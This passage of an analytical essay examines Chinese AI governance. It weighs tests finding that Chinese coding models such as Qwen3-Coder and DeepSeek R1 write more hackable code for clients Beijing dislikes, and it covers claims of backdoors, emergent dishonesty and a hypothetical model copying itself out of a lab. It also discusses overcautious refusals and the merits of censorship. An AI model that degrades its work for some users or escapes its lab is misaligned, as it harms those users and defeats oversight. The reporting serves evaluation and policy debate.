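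That is a mixed result for a theory about Chinese political training. All four Chinese developers work under the same rules, yet only one model showed a large change. Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The samples were also small. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 client descriptions, each combination would have seven or eight runs.

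The most careful of the three tests is the one in Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, another Hirundo publication. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service, which stores users' private secrets, again and again for different clients. It then attacked each running app, so it counted flaws that actually worked. Next it altered the model to remove its alignment with the Communist Party and repeated the test. The Russian news site SecurityLab gives the results before and after:

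| What Hirundo measured | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps: US / Chinese defence contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Apps that leak secrets: Hong Kong democracy group / neutral client | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| Hackable apps when the prompt asked for secure code: US contractor / neutral client | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

Luria says this proves that the weakness is in the model's weights and that removing the political alignment removes the weakness. The first claim is well supported, since Hirundo ran the model itself. The second is less certain, because the share of leaky apps the altered model wrote for neutral clients also fell, from 37 to 30 per cent. The alteration may have improved the model's programming overall and narrowed the gaps as a side effect. Hirundo could test this by giving the original model a similar amount of training on something unrelated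 to politics.

The samples are also small, with 190 apps for most clients and 70 where the prompt asked for secure code. Each gap in the original model would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, notes that Hirundo chose this task from eleven because it showed the clearest gap. It adds that in one of the other comparisons, the altered model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for the neutral client. SecurityLab reported on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, but anoni.net had found no third-party replication by 1 November.

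There are at least two explanations for the gaps. CrowdStrike suggests that pro-Party training taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that the model then behaved badly in general when they appeared. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similarly broad effect in models trained on faulty code, mathematics or medical advice, which became more dishonest on unrelated subjects. Its experiments did not include political training, so CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible but untested.

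The other explanation is that the security of a model's code is fragile. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that small random changes to a prompt can make code less secure, and Qwen3-Coder was among the models it tested. *The Language of Security* (2026) finds that particular parts of a sentence and their position in the prompt also affect security. Fragility explains why a client's name can have an effect, but it explains less well why the worse code so often went to clients Beijing dislikes, unless the companies noticed those cases because they were looking for them.

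None of the three companies found evidence of intent. Luria writes of "early evidence of backdoors", but Booz Allen states that the models generated none. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code.

A reviewer could check for the problem without determining its cause by giving a model the same programming task for many different clients and attacking the resulting apps. Scanning the code would not be enough. SecurityLab reports that the scanner that Hirundo used flagged 2 of 1,840 apps, while real attacks broke into 1,144.

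### Could the same agency run an apolitical review?

Political control has given the CAC power over launches, access to unfiltered chatbots and offices in every province, all of which a new safety agency would need years to acquire. Companies have also built up staff for content control, and according to Bit Wise, the largest probably have whole teams that only control content in services already open to the public. With help from specialists, some of these people could write questions about cyberattacks as easily as questions about Xi Jinping.

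Politics also gives the state a reason to keep paying for these controls. The Party fears unrest every year, whereas a review meant to prevent rare disasters can look like a waste of money after a few years without one. If the politics were removed, the state would need another motive strong enough to let officials delay a popular product. The state security minister's recent warning about American models suggests that fear of foreign cyberattacks might be enough.

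If the same official is responsible for both political and safety controls, political questions will tend to get most of the attention. An official who approved a chatbot that mocked Xi would probably be blamed within hours, while the damage from a model that helped someone write malware might appear months later, with no clear link to the approval.

Companies face a similar imbalance. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments have reasons to tolerate some criticism, because they learn from it about corrupt local officials and failed policies. A developer gets none of that benefit but can be punished for letting too much through, so it blocks more than the state's own censors would. The researchers call the result "a boundary without the machinery that once calibrated it". Such a company may also keep quiet about a worrying test result if it expects punishment instead of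 help.

Secrecy makes that worse. According to a ChatGPT analysis published in Cowhig's *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026), Chinese companies must report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, sometimes within one to four hours, but the public may never hear of them. A chatbot's essay is poor evidence of how Chinese officials behave. Still, the distinction between telling the authorities and telling the public is useful, because other developers can't fix a fault they haven't heard of.

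Stability rules have already suppressed a safety warning in China. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, accusing him of disturbing social order with false comments. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of COVID-19. An engineer who saw a model copy itself out of a laboratory would have reason to fear similar treatment for telling anyone outside the company.

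Chinese institutions publish some unwelcome technical findings. CAICT, for instance, reported how readily Chinese coding models help with attacks. Criticism seems possible when it concerns products and not the Party, but a safety fault caused by political training would be very hard to discuss. To repeat CrowdStrike's test, a Chinese laboratory would have to write hundreds of prompts about Tibet and Falun Gong, and a positive result would suggest that core socialist values make software less secure.

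The White House keeps its framework for testing models secret too, but Americans can press for its release in public and in court.

The state could separate safety review from political review without giving up censorship. A technical institute could test for dangerous abilities and publish its reasons for recommending a delay, while the CAC continued to judge political content under its own name. Developers and the public would then know whether an objection was technical or political. If the CAC ran the technical tests itself, outsiders would have little reason to believe that a refusal "for safety" was really about safety. Protecting people who report faults in good faith would also help, even when their reports embarrass someone.

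### Stability as a public good

Chinese officials and scholars generally reject the idea that security and development conflict. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates a recent statement of this view that Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, published in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Zou first says that criminals' use of face-swapping and voice cloning for fraud has shaken the old trust that "seeing is believing". He quotes Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which supports AI research and computing power in the same sentence as risk monitoring and security supervision. In Zou's view, the law regulates AI without treating it as a danger to contain.

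Zou's examples are mostly ordinary crimes. The wider argument for stability is that it is a public good, something that benefits everybody and that nobody can provide alone. Calm streets, solvent banks and trustworthy emergency warnings are examples. Someone who spreads a rumour during a flood gets the attention, while the harm falls on everyone else, so people left to themselves will spread too many rumours. On this view, the state has to step in, as it does with pollution.

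The Party also argues from history. China went through civil war and the Cultural Revolution before decades of growth lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and Deng and his successors credited political order for that growth. Government white papers accordingly rank the rights to subsistence and development first among human rights. The argument is that a family that is hungry or caught in a riot can't make much use of free speech, so protecting order also protects the other rights.

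One argument for checking chatbots before launch is that a popular service can give the same false answer to millions of people in an afternoon, and a correction the next day may come too late. People who worry about severe risks make a similar argument for testing before release.

The public-order argument is convincing for a fake evacuation order. It is much weaker for a student's question about 1989, since it is hard to see how giving one person an accurate answer 37 years later would start a riot. The findings of Liu and colleagues only partly fit this argument. Chinese models refuse to help organise events even when the events support the government, which we would expect if the aim were to keep public order rather than to flatter the government. But they also refuse requests for criticism that doesn't involve organising anyone. A defender could blame overcautious developers for those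 refusals, but the official standard itself bans harming the national image.

### The human-rights objection and the replies

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on these rights, protects the right to seek and receive information as well as to express opinions. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The treaty allows limits that are set out in law and necessary for national security or public order. A filter against fake disaster warnings could meet those conditions, but a secret list of test questions almost certainly could not, because companies can't see the rules and so block more than any law requires.

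The objection also concerns who decides, because the Party judges its own case when it defines stability to include the absence of threats to its rule. Someone in China who thinks a chatbot's silence about Liu Xiaobo does nothing for public order cannot appeal to an independent court. The three chatbots tested in *Controlling information in the age of AI* followed official narratives strictly, and most closely on China's political system.

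Every country limits speech. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, for example, and European regulators now ban apps that make fake nude pictures. So a content rule doesn't violate human rights just because it limits speech. But a German can argue in a newspaper or in court that the law goes too far, and the people who wrote it can lose the next election.

Another reply is that Western chatbots are also controlled by their owners. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares DeepSeek with the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. A user who distrusts Grok can switch to a competitor that has no reason to protect Musk, but every chatbot that may legally serve the Chinese public must satisfy the same regulator. The comparison is a good argument against letting any one owner dominate the market, but it does little to justify the state's control of the whole market.

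Most Chinese people may value order and accept what they give up for it, as a defender could also argue, but the controls make this hard to establish because people who disagree have reason not to say so. Officials who want to know how much the public values stability need the frank criticism that the filters remove.

The public-good argument is weakest for users outside China. A student in Nairobi who runs Qwen on her own computer gets evasive answers about Tiananmen but doesn't benefit from the social stability in China that those answers are supposed to protect.
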